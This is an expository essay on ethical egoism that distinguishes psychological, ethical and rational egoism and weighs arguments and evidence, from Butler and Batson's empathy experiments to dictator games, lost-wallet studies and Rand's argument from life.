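# Ethical egoism as a basis for morality, and whether self-interest leads to worse outcomes

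## What ethical egoism claims and what it would mean to ground morality

According to ethical egoism, each person morally ought to choose an act if, only if, and because it serves her own interest best. Other people's welfare matters to what she ought to do only when it affects her own. This conflicts with utilitarianism, under which the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, regardless of whose it is. It also conflicts, at least on its face, with common-sense morality, the duties most people accept, such as keeping promises, doing no harm, and helping others when it requires little sacrifice. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), treated egoism as a theory with the same structure as utilitarianism. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, sums up the parallel by saying that the utilitarian aims at the good of all beings, while the egoist ultimately aims only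 at her own.

Philosophers disagree about whether egoism could serve as a basis for morality, or whether self-interest is merely how people tend to behave. They also disagree about its results, since critics charge that people who pursue their own interest end up worse off than people who care about others. Both disputes depend on the words "self-interest", "ground" and "worse". Each has several meanings, and many quick arguments on either side switch between them.

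### Three kinds of egoism

Robert Shaver's *Egoism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes ethical egoism from two related views. Psychological egoism is a claim about motives. It holds that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. An ultimate aim is something she wants for itself and not as a means to something else, so a psychological egoist can agree that people want to help their friends, but holds that they want this for what it brings them. Rational egoism is a claim about reasons. It is worded like ethical egoism, but its "ought" covers whatever a person has most reason to do, counting all reasons and not only moral ones.

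In the formula for ethical egoism, "if" means that a person ought to do whatever best serves her, and "only if" means that she has no duty to do anything else. Alexander Moseley, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism*, describes a weaker version without the "only if", under which promoting one's own good is always moral but passing it up need not be immoral. "Because" makes self-interest the reason an act is right. Many earlier philosophers believed that God arranges the world so that acting morally is always in a person's interest. Someone who believes this can accept the "if and only if" without being an egoist, provided she thinks that something other than her reward makes promise-keeping right.

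One case shows how the three views differ. A woman walking beside a canal sees a stranger drowning within arm's reach, and she can pull him out with no loss beyond a wet sleeve. Nobody is watching, the stranger will never be able to repay her or retaliate, and she won't feel guilty whatever she does. Common-sense morality requires her to reach in. Ethical egoism implies that she has no such duty and, strictly, that she morally ought to walk on, because a dry sleeve is slightly better for her than a wet one. Rational egoism implies that she has most reason to walk on, but it leaves open whether doing so is morally wrong. Someone could consistently believe that walking on is both wrong and the sensible choice in this case. Psychological egoism has no bearing on what she should do. It implies only that if she does reach in, she expects something for herself, perhaps a feeling of pride.

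If she reaches in simply because she wants the man to live, psychological egoism is false. One such rescue is enough to refute it because it is a claim about all ultimate desires, as Joshua May points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*. Ethical and rational egoism could still be true, since a person's failure to do something is no evidence that she had no reason to do it. The remaining combination, egoism about morality without egoism about reasons, is possible in theory, but Shaver thinks few if any people have held it.

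The egoist verdict reverses if walking on would keep her awake for weeks. The rescue is then in her interest, and ethical egoism requires it because it would spare her the sleepless nights.

### What counts as self-interest

In this debate, a person's self-interest is whatever makes her life as a whole go better for her. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Roger Crisp's survey *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts their answers into hedonism, desire theories, objective list theories and hybrids of these.

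For hedonists, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. The standard test of this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life. You would never know that they were fake. If hedonism is correct, an egoist who can plug in ought to. Many people think that would be a bad mistake, though Crisp warns against treating their reaction as a quick refutation of hedonism. A hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so a pleasure-seeker would benefit from having this reaction.

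Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Someone on the experience machine who wanted to write a novel doesn't get what she wants, because she only seems to write one. But it is hard to decide which desires should count. Counting only present desires fails because an angry adolescent may briefly want to shoot himself to spite his mother. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime also fails. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without seeming to improve it. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. A difficult case for this view is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed, wants above all to count the blades of grass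 on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her.

On an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Hybrid theorists answer the charge of élitism by counting such goods only when she also enjoys or desires them. The important question for egoism is whether virtue is on the list. If it is, the woman at the canal is better off for reaching in, and the egoist's duties are close to everyone else's. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle all held some version of this view. Shaver finds it implausible that virtue benefits a person whose preferences all favour ignoring others and rest on no false beliefs. Another problem is that an egoist who holds this view must know what virtue requires before she can work out what serves her, so her self-interest can hardly be what makes virtue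 right.

Desire theories of self-interest are most plausible when they count only self-regarding desires, such as the desire for one's own pleasure, though the exact boundary is controversial. If every desire counted as self-interested because it is the person's own, a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others would be as self-interested as one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself, since each does what he most wants. Psychological egoism would then be true of all intentional action, whatever people do, although its defenders meant it as an empirical theory that evidence could in principle refute. Ethical egoism would become the instruction to do whatever best satisfies one's preferences, which for a devoted philanthropist would mean giving everything away, so it would no longer contrast with concern for others.

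People often confuse self-interest with selfishness, egotism and doing what one feels like at the moment. Selfishness implies some disregard for other people, so a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody is self-interested but not selfish. Egotism is an inflated opinion of one's own importance, which an egoist may not have. Doing what one feels like can also go against one's self-interest. Moseley gives the example of a lone castaway who swims all day when he should be gathering food. There is nobody else for him to wrong, but an ethical egoist would still say he acts immorally by failing to look after himself.

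### What it would take to ground morality

In the strict sense, a theory grounds morality if it explains why right acts are right. People also say a theory grounds morality when it correctly identifies which acts are right, or when it gives people a reason to act morally. A theory can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others.

Egoism's verdicts are better than its reputation suggests. Everyone needs the cooperation of others, and a person who breaks promises whenever it benefits her will soon find nobody willing to accept them, so an egoist has reason to keep her word and do her share. But this reasoning depends on other people's power to reward or punish her, and the stranger in the canal has none. Egoism can also get priorities wrong. Somebody might gain more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief, and egoism would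 then put the opera hall first. Ayn Rand, the novelist who made egoism popular in the twentieth century, discussed the drowning stranger in *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1964). She held that rescuing him is proper when the danger to oneself is minimal and immoral when it is great. She considered even the safe rescue an act of generosity and not a moral duty. Her view matches common sense about what a decent person would do at the canal, but not about whether the rescue is obligatory.

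An egoist who closed all these gaps would still have to explain why it is wrong to stamp on someone's gouty toes out of spite. Neera Badhwar and Roderick Long raise this objection to Rand in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010). The egoist has to answer that stamping harms the person who does it. Asked why, she may reply that spite and injustice are bad for the person who practises them. But the stamping is unjust only because of what it does to the victim. If it had cured the gout, and the person had stamped for that purpose, there would be no injustice to harm that person. The egoist's explanation therefore has to appeal to the victim's pain before it can appeal to self-interest.

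An egoist can escape this circle by pointing to harms that don't depend on injustice, such as revenge or a bad reputation. She then has to accept that a stamp nobody could trace to her would not be wrong. Alternatively, she can insist that the ordinary explanation is mistaken and offer a replacement. Either way, she cannot rely on the ordinary explanation herself. In Kraut's terms, an egoist can approve of cooperation but not of an altruistic justification for it.

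Egoism looks strongest when it explains why people should comply with morality. A person may admit that breaking a promise is wrong and wonder why she should care, and few people would be puzzled by the answer "you will be better off keeping it". A utilitarian might correctly explain why breaking the promise is wrong and still not motivate her to keep it. But a reason to comply doesn't explain what makes an act right. The threat of prison gives a thief a strong reason to respect property without explaining why theft is wrong. Egoism also gives people a reason to comply only when they benefit from it, so it gives the woman at the canal no reason. Shaver advises ethical egoists to defend rational egoism instead, which means dropping the claim about moral rightness and keeping the claim about reasons. They could then try to recover the moral claim by adding the premise that the best moral theory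 must identify what a person has most reason to do.

### Worse for whom

"Self-interest leads to worse outcomes" is just as ambiguous. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, separates the meanings. The police hold two suspects apart and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to confess. The sentences in Moseley's version, in years, are these:

| Choices | A serves | B serves | Total |
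|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A confesses, B stays silent | ½ | 10 | 10½ |
| Both confess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other confesses, she serves five years instead of ten, and if the other stays silent, she serves six months instead of two years. But if both confess, both serve five years when they could have served two, so following self-interest leaves both worse off. If only one confesses, their combined sentence is ten and a half years, the highest of any outcome, but the one who confesses serves only six months, so the outcome is worse in total without being worse for everyone.

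The paradox of hedonism, which Crisp describes, is a better example of an outcome that is worse for the person herself. Someone who keeps checking whether she is maximising her pleasure cannot lose herself in a book or a game, and so misses the pleasure it would have given her.

How strongly worse outcomes count against egoism depends on which of these meanings applies. A lower total of welfare troubles a utilitarian, but an ethical egoist doesn't judge actions by the total, which is also hard to calculate because welfare can't be added across people as easily as years in prison. Harm to the egoist herself does count by her own standard, but it may show only that she should pursue her interest less directly, which is advice an egoist can take. Outcomes that are worse for every member of a group are the hardest to assess, because each prisoner can wish that both had stayed silent and still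 have no self-interested reason to stay silent.

The same distinction separates ethical egoism from what Moseley calls conditional egoism, which approves of self-interest only as long as it benefits society. Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest is an example. Smith judged self-interest by the public good and thought it should be stopped where it damaged that good, a condition no ethical egoist could accept.

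### Who has held the view

Few famous philosophers are undisputed ethical egoists. Thomas Hobbes is usually named first, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars now widely reject the once dominant view that his moral theory rests on psychological egoism. Some still read him as a rule egoist, who holds that people should follow the rules that serve them best, while others read him as a divine command theorist or a virtue ethicist. Sidgwick took the egoist's method seriously and saw no way to prove it wrong, but he did not adopt it. Max Stirner, who wrote *The Ego and Its Own* (1844) in German, urged readers to become egoists, and Leopold explains in *Max Stirner and Perfectionism* that Stirner meant they should master themselves. A miser driven by greed is not an egoist in this sense, however much he gains. Stirner also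 rejected moral duty altogether, and Clark asks in *Max Stirner's Egoism* whether nihilism would be the better label. Rand is the clearest case, although commentators still dispute whether the ultimate value in her ethics is survival, survival as a rational being, or happiness.

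## Whether self-interest is a default of human behaviour or a morality

People who call self-interest natural can mean different things. Some mean that people mostly, or always, act from self-interest. Others mean that nobody needs moral teaching to look after herself, so morality begins only where something restrains self-interest. Sceptics about ethics may mean that egoism is what remains if nobody can justify any moral claim. Experiments provide evidence on the first claim and, to some extent, the second, while the third is a matter for argument. None of these claims is ethical egoism, so an egoist who starts from one of them needs a further argument.

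### Butler's stone and the soldier on the grenade

Psychological egoism is appealing because it seems to fit ordinary observation. People pursue their own advantage much of the time, apparently generous acts often turn out to have a selfish motive, and parents and governments rely on rewards and punishments. Joshua May, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion took this as a refutation, Lincoln replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, since the thought of the sow worrying would have bothered him all day.

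Joseph Butler, an English bishop, published the classic objection to psychological egoism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). People enjoy eating food and would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The enjoyment comes from getting something they already wanted, so they must have wanted something besides enjoyment. Likewise, people sometimes benefit from helping others, for instance by enjoying it, and in some of these cases they would not have benefited unless they had wanted to help. Butler's followers conclude that people sometimes want things other than their own benefit, so psychological egoism is false. C. D. Broad thought Butler had refuted the theory completely.

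Butler's premises leave open which desires are ultimate. In a 1998 book on the evolution of unselfish behaviour, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson describe someone who wants pleasure, believes that eating will bring it, therefore wants food, and enjoys the meal. He has the appetite Butler says he must have, but he is still an egoist. Butler's defenders could insist that enjoyment requires an ultimate desire for the food, but the egoist denies this. Shaver, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the egoist a similar reply about helping. Someone who enjoys helping must want something in particular, but she may want to be the person who helps, because she likes power, and not care whether the others do well.

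Butler's point still weakens one popular argument for egoism. A runner who comes second is happy if she wanted a place in the top three and miserable if she wanted to win, so her pleasure depends on what she wanted beforehand. Feeling good after a good deed is therefore poor evidence that the feeling was the aim. Lincoln's peace of mind is what one would expect if he had cared about the piglets.

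The soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is harder for an egoist to explain, since he will not be alive to enjoy any reward. The usual explanation is that dying spared him years of guilt. Shaver accepts that this may be true of some soldiers but sees no reason to believe it of all of them. Moreover, a soldier who would feel guilty for letting his comrades die probably already wanted to do right by them.

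Some egoists defend psychological egoism with an account of how people develop. On this account, infants want only things for themselves, learn that pleasing others brings rewards, and eventually want to please others for its own sake. But a soldier who now wants to save others for its own sake refutes psychological egoism, however he came to have that desire. William James compared this kind of mistake to thinking that a steamship crosses the ocean in order to burn coal, because it burns coal all the way. Arguing from "selfish genes" to selfish people is the same mistake. A thirsty person wants water, even though thirst may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to pass on their genes.

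To defend the theory, an egoist would have to show that concern for others fades once it is no longer rewarded. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote thought that behaviourism, the psychology of learning by reward and punishment, might provide this evidence, because some behaviourists held that learned motives die out when the basic rewards behind them stop. Psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism, and Shaver finds no good evidence that concern for others depends on such rewards.

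### Batson's experiments

Asking the soldier why he acted would not settle the matter, because people are often wrong about their own motives. The social psychologist Daniel Batson therefore looked for situations in which an egoist and an altruist would behave differently. He began with a finding from the 1970s that people who feel more empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. Batson proposed that empathy makes people want the other person's relief for its own sake. A defender of psychological egoism can reply that empathy makes helping more rewarding, or failing to help more unpleasant.

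Batson and his colleagues gave ordinary people a chance to help someone who seemed to be in need. In each experiment they removed one possible selfish reason for helping, or separated it from the needy person's relief. If people had been helping for that reason, those who felt strong empathy should have helped less, or cared about something other than whether the need was met.

| Selfish reason for helping | What Batson did | What happened |
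|---|---|---|
| To stop feeling distressed by the sight of need | Offered an easy way out, such as leaving the viewing room | People with high empathy helped no less |
| To avoid other people's disapproval | Let them believe that their choice would stay secret | They helped no less |
| To avoid guilt | Let them believe that few others had volunteered, which gave them an excuse | They helped no less |
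| To feel good about having helped | Compared their moods when they did the helping and when they could not | Their mood depended on whether the person still needed help |

The logic is clearest in the test for distress. If someone helps only because the sight of suffering upsets her, we would expect her to leave the room when that is easier than helping, as it usually is. One weakness of the test is that she may expect to stay upset after she leaves. According to Shaver, an experiment that addressed this worry also supported Batson's view.

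In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed a different egoistic explanation, in which empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that helping the other is partly a way of helping oneself. May doubts this because people who feel empathy don't believe they exist in two bodies. If they were merely confused about where they ended and the other person began, their behaviour should be confused too, but people who help usually know well whom they are helping.

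An egoist can always suggest another hidden reward to explain an apparently selfless act. Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed this literature in 2010 and thought that Batson's work had advanced the debate but not ended it. Still, the egoist needs a hidden reward in every case, and the proposed rewards that were specific enough for Batson to test did badly as explanations.

Sober and Wilson, who were not convinced by Batson's evidence, used evolution to argue against egoism. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure has to notice that her child is in distress, feel pain at it, and believe that helping is the best way to stop the pain. Care fails if any of these steps fails. A parent who ultimately wants her child to do well needs fewer steps, so natural selection should have favoured her. Shaver finds the argument inconclusive because selection often works through feelings,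 as when fear makes people run from danger, and because a strong motive that depends on several steps may produce more care than a weak but direct one.

The hedonist version of psychological egoism holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. In 1990 Carolyn Morillo defended this view by arguing that the brain's reward centre, which drives behaviour, is also its pleasure centre. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later manipulated rats' brains and found that a rat's drive to get something can change without a matching change in how much the rat enjoys it. This removes much of the support for Morillo's argument, though an egoist who does not equate welfare with pleasure can accept the finding.

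### Dictator games and lost wallets

Economists have tested whether people will give up money for strangers. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player a sum such as $10 and lets her share as much of it as she likes with a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money would keep everything. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money (cited in Flage, *Taking games*, 2024). *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović, 2022), a meta-analysis of 136 versions of the game, found that women gave more than men. Its average gift was 29.6%, as cited in *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts*.

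Flage pooled 39 experiments on a reversed version, in which the second player starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Someone who wants only money should again leave the other player with nothing. Across 7,262 decisions, dictators left the other player 35.5% of the money when taking and 27.5% when giving. The difference is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but people who simply valued the other player's income at a fixed rate would be expected to leave the same share in both versions. Most people seem to think that taking is worse than not giving, and in one experiment players gave up money to avoid being in a position to take. But when dictators may either give money or take a little from the other player, they give less on average than when they may only give.

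These results show that a large share of people do not simply maximise their own money, even when the recipient can neither repay nor punish them. They are weaker evidence about ultimate motives, because a dictator may give to feel decent or to look decent to the experimenter. Flage also found that people take less when the money is imaginary, so generosity depends partly on how little it costs. Researchers disagree about how much the game reveals about life outside the laboratory. *Gender differences in dictator giving* reports that people who give more in the game also tend to return money, donate to charity and help with tasks that take effort. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* instead addresses whether such games measure social preferences, such as a preference for fairness, at all. In public goods experiments, several people choose how much to pay into a common fund,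 so their choices may also depend on what they expect the others to do.

A field study of lost wallets avoids some of these doubts because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues describe handing in "lost" wallets at public and private institutions and recording whether the person who received each one contacted the owner. They varied how much money was inside. The study used 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Moral concerns override desire to profit from finding a lost wallet* (2019).

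Lost wallets came back more often when they held more money, the opposite of what would be expected if people weighed only the money. An outside expert told Scientific American that the pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. PsyBlog puts the reporting rate for wallets with a large sum at 72%. Neither the general public nor professional economists predicted the result.

An egoist has two replies. The employee at the counter may have feared getting caught, and may have feared it more when more money was missing. Or she may have wanted to go on thinking of herself as honest. Cohn gave the University of Zurich a similar explanation, that people value their self-image as honest more than a short-term gain. People also told the researchers that the more money a wallet contains, the more keeping it feels like stealing. But this second reply has the same difficulty as the soldier's guilt, because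 keeping the money can damage a person's self-image only if she already thinks that keeping it is wrong.

The economists' failed prediction fits a wider pattern. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner claimed that people overestimate how much self-interest determines what others think and do. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* confirmed this in two close replications, with 800 participants in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom, by comparing people's actual intentions with other people's estimates of them. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, reports similar results for lying and cheating, and says that people who learned the true figures became less keen on heavy workplace surveillance. Molnar and Heintz's participants expected others to sacrifice some money for a partner when predicting specific choices, but greatly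 overestimated selfish motives when asked about them directly.

Balg (2026), in *The problem of student egoism and its implications for ethics education*, cites a 2002 study in which people exaggerated their selfish motives, apparently to seem reasonable, and another in which people reacted with anger and confusion to others who acted against their own interest. Lincoln's remark about the sow would fit this pattern. If people expect selfish motives and are embarrassed by generous ones, their habit of finding an ulterior motive behind every good deed is weak evidence for psychological egoism.

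### Predominant egoism

In 1986 the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a more defensible view, predominant egoism, according to which people rarely act unselfishly, and then typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are their friends, family or favourite causes. The view allows exceptions, so a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does not refute it, though other evidence could.

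The dictator games fit Kavka's view reasonably well. Dictators keep about 70% of a small windfall on average, and more than a third of them give nothing. The lost wallets fit it less well. The owners were strangers, yet people returned wallets more often when they held more money, even though the temptation to keep them was greater. An extra $50 is worth about as much to the finder as to the owner, so Kavka's condition of a small sacrifice and a large gain does not explain why adding money made people more honest. The keys inside may have mattered more to the owner than to anyone else, but that was equally true when the wallet held no money. The evidence fits "mostly self-interested, with regular exceptions for honesty and small sacrifices" better than "always self-interested". Whether those exceptions are rare depends on how often people have such opportunities in everyday life.

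### Whether self-interest needs teaching

Someone who thinks that self-interest is the default may point out that children have to learn kindness through praise and punishment, while nobody has to teach them to want sweets. Egoists have used the same observation to argue that concern for others is only ever a means to rewards. Some children do need such teaching, but this does not show that all children learn concern that way. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2007 that children as young as 14 months will spontaneously help a person who seems to need it. Children that young seem unlikely to have learned that helping brings rewards. An egoist could reply that they are born believing this, so the study does not establish an altruistic motive. However, it does count against the claim that concern for others always comes from reward and punishment.

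Self-interest covers a person's whole life, and people have to learn some of it. Children who want sweets have to learn to brush their teeth, and adults put a good deal of effort into teaching one another to save money and stop smoking.

Even if self-interest were untaught, it would not follow that morality consists in restraining it, because how people acquire a tendency does not determine whether they ought to act on it. Toddlers also help others without being taught, and that does not place helping outside morality.

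### From what people do to what they ought to do

The best-known bridge from psychological to ethical egoism is the principle that "ought implies can": a person has a moral duty to do something only if she is able to do it. If people can act only in their own interest, the thought goes, nobody can have a duty to do anything else. The philosopher John Tilley tried to turn this thought into a proper argument. Tilley (2022), in *Does Psychological Egoism Entail Ethical Egoism?*, found no better version than one that runs as follows:

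1. A person can do an act only if she believes that it is in her interest. (This is psychological egoism.)
2. A person morally ought to do an act only if she can do it.
3. So a person morally ought to do an act only if she believes that it is in her interest.
4. If an act is morally right, the person morally ought to do it.
5. If a person believes that an act is in her interest, it is at least as good for her as any other act open to her.
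6. So if an act is morally right, it is at least as good for her as any other.
7. If an act is at least as good for her as any other, it is morally right.
8. So an act is morally right if and only if it is at least as good for her as any other.

Tilley thinks that steps 4 and 5 are plainly false. Someone with two equally good options acts rightly by choosing either, but has no duty to choose one over the other. A belief that an act is in one's interest can be mistaken, or it can be true even when much better acts are available. For example, a smoker may rightly believe that a cigarette will do her some good. Step 7 is also a problem because it is the "if" half of ethical egoism, so anyone who doubts the theory will doubt it too.

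An egoist might try to rescue step 5 by strengthening step 1, so that a person can do only what she believes is *best* for her. Tilley considers this unfair to psychological egoism, since people often pursue an immediate benefit without asking whether something else would serve them better. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that right acts and self-interested acts are the same acts. Grounding morality in self-interest also requires showing that acts are right *because* they are self-interested.

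In that paper Tilley accepted, like nearly everyone who discusses the argument, that "can" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Tilley (2025) later dropped that assumption in *Psychological Egoism and Ought-Implies-Can*, so step 3 no longer follows. He imagines a man named Tai who has carelessly failed to notice that some act is in his interest, despite clear evidence. Nothing else prevents him from doing it. If psychological egoism is true, Tai in one sense cannot do the act, because he lacks a belief he needs to form the intention. But the act is still one of his options in the ordinary sense, because it is within his power and he could easily correct the lapse.

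The principle that ought implies can requires "can" in its ordinary sense. Suppose a driver on a busy highway stops paying attention and doesn't notice the traffic lights. She then lacks the beliefs she would need to decide to brake. If "can" had the narrow psychological sense, she would have no duty to stop at the lights until she noticed them, and inattention would be an excuse. One might answer that her only duty during the lapse is to pay attention. Tilley replies that drivers have this duty largely because they have duties to heed the lights and stay in their lane, and they still have those duties when they stop paying attention.

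If we separate the two senses, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that a person morally ought to do an act only if she believes it is in her interest or could reasonably come to believe this, given the facts and reasoning accessible to her. This leaves much of common-sense morality in place even if psychological egoism is true, because most people could reasonably come to see that keeping promises and treating others decently serves them in some way. It still rules out a duty in a case like the canal rescue, where by stipulation the woman has nothing to gain and so no good reason to think she does. But the conclusion only limits what can be a duty. It does not imply that a person ought to do what is best for her, or that self-interest makes anything right.

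The same distinction protects ethical egoism from another argument that starts with psychological egoism. Suppose an act would be best for a woman but she doesn't realise it. Psychological egoism implies that she cannot do it, so, by the principle that ought implies can, she has no duty to do it. But ethical egoism implies that she does. Critics conclude that the two kinds of egoism are incompatible. Tilley points out that this argument uses "can" in two senses in the same way. She cannot yet form the intention to do the act, but the act is open to her, and the principle requires only that.

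A related argument for ethical egoism holds that moral judgments must be able to motivate the people who make them. If only self-interest motivates people, then only egoist judgments qualify. Shaver gives several replies. People do not always withdraw a moral judgment on learning that the person they are judging could not have been moved to act on it. Moral judgments may need only be able to motivate people who are fully rational, in which case evidence about actual people is irrelevant. The argument also requires that no one can make an uncompensated sacrifice, but predominant egoism, the version that the evidence does not rule out, implies only that such sacrifices are uncommon.

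Another objection is that ethical egoism is pointless because it tells people to do what they already do. But even if people always seek their own benefit, as psychological egoism claims, they sometimes fail to do what is best for them, because they misjudge their interests or give in to temptation. A person who skips the dentist to lie in the sun expects some benefit from it, but ethical egoism implies that she acts wrongly if the toothache will harm her more than the afternoon benefits her. An egoist can therefore criticise plenty of conduct, and such imprudence is no more evidence against egoism than lying is evidence against a duty to be honest. But the egoist can't then recommend the theory because it fits how people naturally behave, since it is partly meant to correct that behaviour.

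### Egoism as a fallback

Many people come to egoism without relying on any theory of motives. Balg, who writes about university ethics teaching, describes students who notice that almost every moral question is controversial, conclude that moral authority is an illusion, and infer that everyone may as well do what is best for herself. Daniel Putman, whose 1998 paper Balg builds on, called egoism a convenient fallback for students because it spares them from judging whether others are right or wrong. He added that students usually have few people depending on them, and so have little experience that would make other moral views attractive.

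Nobody knows how common this is among students. Balg relies on scattered remarks by philosophers and teachers, and on old psychological studies that were not about students in particular and did not separate psychological egoism from ethical or rational egoism. Students may also confuse these views without noticing. For example, "Mother Teresa did it for herself" is about motives, while "morality was invented by the powerful to control the weak" is about the authority of moral rules.

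The inference itself fails if its conclusion is ethical egoism, because someone who believes that nothing is morally right or wrong has to reject the claim that serving oneself is morally right. Balg therefore connects this line of thought with rational egoism instead. But rational egoism is still a claim about what people should do. It holds that everyone has most reason to serve her own lifelong good, whatever she cares about. Philosophers dispute that too, so a student who gave up on morality because people disagree about it should be just as doubtful about rational egoism. The present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves her current aims, assumes less. If the woman at the canal has given up on morality but wants above all for the stranger to live, this theory implies that she should reach in.

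## The arguments in favour of ethical egoism

Treating egoism as a fallback gives no reason to think that self-interest makes acts right, and neither does psychological egoism, as we have seen. Egoists have better arguments. Some start from ordinary observations about helping and trade, and Ayn Rand's starts from the nature of living things.

### Leaving other people alone

In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, a widely used textbook, James Rachels sets out an argument that concern for others defeats itself. In a fuller form it runs as follows:

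1. Each person knows her own wants and needs better than anyone else does.
2. So people who try to look after others will often get it wrong, and will intrude on their lives in the process.
3. Charity also demeans those who receive it, because it implies that they can't cope alone.
4. People ought to adopt whichever policy is best for everyone concerned.
5. So each person ought to look after her own interests and leave others to look after theirs.

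Step 1 is true of most adults most of the time, though a doctor may know better than her patient what will cure him. But the man drowning in the canal knows what he needs and can't get it, and pulling him out neither intrudes on him nor demeans him. An egoist can reply that the argument is about help nobody asked for, such as an uncle trying to reorganise your finances. That is a good reason not to meddle, but common-sense morality already discourages meddling and still includes a duty to help.

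Rand's ideal of the trader gives step 3 more substance. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, Rand (1964) describes a trader as someone who earns what he gets, neither gives nor takes the undeserved, and deals with others as independent equals. On this view, giving someone unearned help means treating him as a dependant. But people can help a stranger in trouble without thinking him inferior, and Rand approved of rescuing people when it was safe to do so.

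Step 4 causes the most trouble for an egoist because it makes other people's welfare the reason for leaving them alone, and she doesn't accept that reason. Suppose a woman enjoys running her neighbours' lives and they have no way to make her regret it. This argument implies that she ought to stop, while ethical egoism implies that she ought to carry on. Rachels similarly argued that someone persuaded by the argument may behave like an egoist, but for an unselfish reason.

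### Everyone doing better

A similar argument appeals to results:

1. If each person pursues her own interest, everyone does better than if people tried to serve one another.
2. People ought to act in whatever way makes everyone better off.
3. So each person ought to pursue her own interest.

Egoists can support step 1 by pointing out that people who specialise and trade produce far more than they could alone. Critics answer with cases like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both prisoners do worse by following their own interest than they would by cooperating. Egoists usually reply by adding rules against force and fraud, as Rand did. Step 1 then concerns self-interest within those rules, and whether evidence from markets supports it is an empirical question.

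Even if they do, the argument doesn't establish ethical egoism. Suppose the treasurer of a pension fund can take all the money and live in luxury on a South Sea island that has no extradition treaty, leaving hundreds of old people in poverty. Fred Feldman used this case against egoism in a 1978 textbook, as Burgess-Jackson (2012) recounts in *Taking Egoism Seriously*. Step 2 implies that the treasurer should leave the money alone, since taking it doesn't make everyone better off. Ethical egoism implies that he should take it. The argument therefore supports self-interest only as a policy to follow where it works. A utilitarian could accept every step and encourage self-interest only while the results were good.

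An egoist might replace step 2 with the claim that each person ought to do what makes *her* better off. But that claim is already egoism, so the appeal to general benefit adds no support. Or she might say that it is in her own interest for everyone to be an egoist. This is doubtful, because she would probably gain more by being the only egoist among generous people. The argument is still useful as a defence, because if a utilitarian objects that egoism harms everyone, an egoist can dispute this on the utilitarian's own terms.

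Rand did not base her argument for egoism on the general good. She thought that moralists who made "the good of society" their standard had substituted society for God and allowed the majority to do as it pleased with everyone else.

### Rand's argument from life

Rand's argument starts with the question of why anyone needs values at all. In a condensed form it runs:

1. A value is something that an entity acts to gain or keep, and only an entity with something at stake can have values.
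2. Only living things have something at stake, because only they must keep acting in certain ways to go on existing.
3. So a living thing's ultimate value is its own life, and whatever supports its life is good for it.
4. Human beings have no automatic means of survival. They live by thinking and by productive work.
5. Each person ought always to do whatever promotes what is valuable for her.
6. So each person ought to support her own life, in the way proper to a rational being.

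Rand doesn't state step 5. The philosopher Michael Huemer added it because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, he splits the argument into thirteen steps and finds eight flaws.

To support step 2, Rand imagined an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect. She argued that it would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values. Badhwar and Long reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this shows only that an entity must be capable of being harmed to have values. Real robots aren't alive, but they can break. Huemer points out that a cloud, which isn't alive either, has to keep absorbing water to go on existing. In his 1971 article *On the Randian Argument*, Robert Nozick asked why the robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing, and start acting on its values.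 According to Check Your Premises, a blog on Rand's philosophy, the article began a series of exchanges.

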